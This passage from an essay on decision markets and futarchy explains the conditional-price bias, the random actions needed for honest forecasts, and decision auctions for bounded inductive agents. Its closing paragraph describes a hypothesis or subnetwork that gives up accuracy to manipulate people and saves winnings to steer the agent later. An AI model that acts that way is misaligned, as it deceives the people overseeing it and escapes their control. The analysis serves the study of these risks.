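*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that markets can create the bias without any outside information. Suppose the economy will be worth 100 in good times and 50 in bad, both equally likely, and someone proposes a bronze bull that costs 5 and does nothing. If traders believe that markets approve such monuments in 80 percent of good times and 20 percent of bad ones, they will expect the economy to be worth 85 if the bull is approved and 60 if it is rejected. The market then approves the bull, and traders who bet against it because it wastes money lose their bets.

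But with these numbers the market always approves the bull, so approval stops being evidence of good times. The essay assumes a link between approval and the economy without deriving it from how the traders behave. The link can last only while traders are unsure what the market will decide, so the argument returns to Hanson's sequence.

Manifold users also ran a rock-paper-scissors contest between decision markets and an opponent. In each round, the opponent fixed his move, and traders then chose the markets' move through conditional bets. The markets won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win about half of such contests.

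Both sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often real institutions can avoid the dangerous sequence. A programmer could avoid it more easily inside an agent, by making the agent act as soon as it has set the prices and use only information the traders also have. That would correct the greenhouse prices on days when the agent might take either action, but traders would still have no reason to correctly price an action that the agent is certain not to take.

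### Why honest prices require random actions

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent. If the expert honestly corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70 percent, the manager hires A. The expert then profits from correcting A's price and loses nothing by lying about B, because B is not hired and the prediction is never tested.

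Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make an honest report strictly better for each expert than any other report if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices. To see why random choice is necessary, suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will certainly not take. Any given report earns both experts the same amount on average, so the same reports are best for both, and no payment rule can make each expert do strictly best by reporting their own belief.

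Random choice is also sufficient, because the payment for each action can be divided by the probability of choosing it. If the manager hires A with probability 5 percent, a correct forecast about A earns 20 times as much when A is hired, so its average value is the same as if it always counted. The expert no longer gains by changing which developer the manager hires.

The manager must sometimes hire the apparently worse developer, and the less often this happens, the more the market's sponsor can lose. With b at $5, the sponsor's maximum loss rises from $3.47 to $69 for an action with a 5 percent chance of being chosen, and to $347 for one with a 1 percent chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) gives these losses and highly variable payments as reasons to look for an alternative.

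The theorem assumes that experts can see the prices they are about to change. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception in which people report simultaneously. Unlike traders who can watch the price, they don't know what the others will say, so each thinks any decision is possible, and the decision itself need not be random.

### Bidding for control

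An agent could avoid pricing the actions it doesn't take. In *On impact certificates*, Demski describes a simple *decision auction*, which sells one share in action A and one in action B, carries out the action whose share sold for more, and refunds the other buyer. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of agents that can choose through repeated auctions.

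The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks one option from a list and receives a reward between $0 and $1. The theory assigns no reward to the other options, because what they would have paid may depend on the agent's choice. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 50 cents and an offer that pays $1 only if the agent's program, run on this problem, takes the 50 cents. An agent that takes the offer always gets nothing, even though the offer seems better whenever the agent takes the 50 cents.

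A *hypothesis* is any rule that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get from each choice. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a given class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions. One is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

(1/T) Σ (estimate − reward) has a limit of at most zero as the number of rounds T grows

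(If the average never settles, it must still stay below any positive number from some round on.) The other condition is *coverage*. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommended. The record of the hypothesis on those tests is

Σ (reward − promise)

and this must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

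An agent could meet the first condition by always estimating zero and choosing badly. Coverage prevents this, because a hypothesis whose recommendations always earned the 60 cents it predicted would then keep predicting more than the agent's estimate without ever failing a test.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts from that action, or all its money if it has less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

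Suppose Ada, Ben and Cyd are now hypotheses with their usual budgets. In each round, the agent can take a sure 60 cents or bet on a new distant binary digit of pi. The bet pays $1 if the digit is 1. Ada, Ben and Cyd recommend the bet and promise 95, 70 and 10 cents respectively. A fourth hypothesis, Eve, recommends the sure payment and promises 60 cents. If half of the digits are 1s, the auctions go roughly as follows.

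| Rounds | Winner | Winning bid | Average reward | Winner's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 43 | Ada | 95 cents | 50 cents | −45 cents |
| 44 to 240 | Ben | 70 cents | 50 cents | −20 cents |
| After 240 | Eve | 60 cents | 60 cents | None |

A good hypothesis might lose its money through bad luck, so each one also receives a small allowance. In the published version, all hypotheses start with nothing, and hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects eventually gets another test. But the combined allowance for all hypotheses shrinks towards zero from round to round. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the sum of these allowances, which averages about 1.2 cents a round over the first 1,000 rounds.

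Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these agents need only slightly more computing time than their hypotheses. They do need more, because with the same time limit, some hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise $1 without ever being tested. If an efficient rule can identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. If an option's rewards are unpredictable given the agent's computing power but have a known average, the agent earns at least that average. So it learns to bet on digits of pi when the sure payment is below 50 cents and to take the payment when it is above.

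Another theorem shows how little the criterion can require. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would earn more by defecting whatever the other did. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 70 cents each, mutual defection pays 30, and defecting against a cooperator pays $1. An agent must test a hypothesis that recommends defection and promises $1, but the tests don't have to be representative. In the proof, each agent tests defection only in rounds when the other defects too, so the hypothesis earns 30 cents each time and the agent can reject it. Defection looks unprofitable for the same reason that closing the shutters looked harmful. Mutual cooperation is good for both agents, but the theorem also allows many other outcomes, and the criterion doesn't select among them.

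A winning bid differs from the prices in the earlier markets. Given the same three opinions, Kelly bettors set a price of 51 cents, but the auction starts at 95 cents because the most optimistic hypothesis wins. Cyd's low promise has no effect, since a hypothesis can't bet against another one and can only recommend something else. A losing bid is hard to interpret, because a bid of 30 cents might come from a hypothesis that promises 90 cents but is short of money. The bids also needn't obey the laws of probability, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could ensure that they do.

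After many tests, a winning bid is best read as the average reward the agent can expect from following the winner's advice. It doesn't measure the reward the same action would have brought in rounds when the agent chose something else.

### Limiting influence and controlling budgets

Each way of keeping such a market honest has a cost. One is to choose a payment rule that leaves a forecaster little to gain from influencing events. Suppose a forecaster who honestly reports p expects to earn G(p). For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster's best announcement, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

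p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The left side is the error in the announcement, and f′(p) measures how strongly the announcement affects the event. If that influence is bounded, a rule with a small enough ratio G′/G″ makes the error as small as we like. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that such rules exist for two outcomes but not for three or more. Even with two outcomes, these rules may ensure only accuracy. With G(p) = e^(20p), for example, the newspaper's forecaster would be wrong by only about two percentage points. But it would earn far more from likely events than unlikely ones, so it would announce about 95 percent and cause a bank run.

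*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters instead. If each forecaster's reward is its score minus its rival's, neither gains from making the world more predictable when this raises both scores equally. But a forecaster with better information than its rival could still gain by steering events towards questions where its advantage is greatest.

Random actions help test actions that would otherwise go untested, but a few of them may not be enough. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that if a coin decides 5 percent of cases and all bets stand, a monument that the market would approve in 80 percent of good times is still approved in 78.5 percent of them, so the price barely improves. Refunding every bet except those on randomly chosen actions would remove the bias but make manipulation cheap. In the essay's example, a coin decides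 1 percent of cases, and officials usually follow the prices in the rest. A contractor who keeps the price of its own bid high loses money on its bets only 0.5 percent of the time and wins the contract 79 percent of the time, so it could afford to risk about 160 times the contract's value. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this by increasing the payments on rare actions, which is also why the sponsor's possible losses are so large.

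Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer don't want rationality to depend on random choice. Many learning methods use random choice to minimize *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets and what the best alternative would have paid. Suppose an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2 dollars, and option 2 always pays p/4 dollars more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 75 cents and has a regret of 25 cents. One that always takes option 2 earns 25 cents and has no regret. The auction leads to option 1 because it counts only rewards the agent receives. The theory usually agrees here with *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, and not only by what it causes. People who think rational agents should look only at causes will consider this a flaw in the auction.

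The remaining safeguard is to control budgets. A larger allowance lets unlucky hypotheses be tested again sooner, but it also lets bad ones regain control more often. With the published allowance, a hypothesis that needs another 30 cents in round 1,000 gets it by about round 1,350 if it is first on the list, but only by about round 15,000 if it is third. A person could also exclude or overrule suspicious traders, as in Demski's proposal for a human trainer, but someone must judge which traders deserve this. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* reaches the same conclusion about markets that decide on proposals. Some proposers can raise the conditional price of their own proposal without making it more valuable, and the defences require human reviewers.

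Budgets also can't limit what a hypothesis uses its earnings for. The auction is designed to maximize reward in the current round, but today's action can change which decisions the agent faces tomorrow. In Demski's story, part of the machine's network begins to plan ahead. Training preserves it because its predictions are useful, although it sometimes gives up accuracy to manipulate people. A hypothesis could do the same in an auction. If it had saved $20 by promising slightly less than it delivered, it could overbid by 10 cents in 200 later rounds and use those rounds to steer the agent in any direction.
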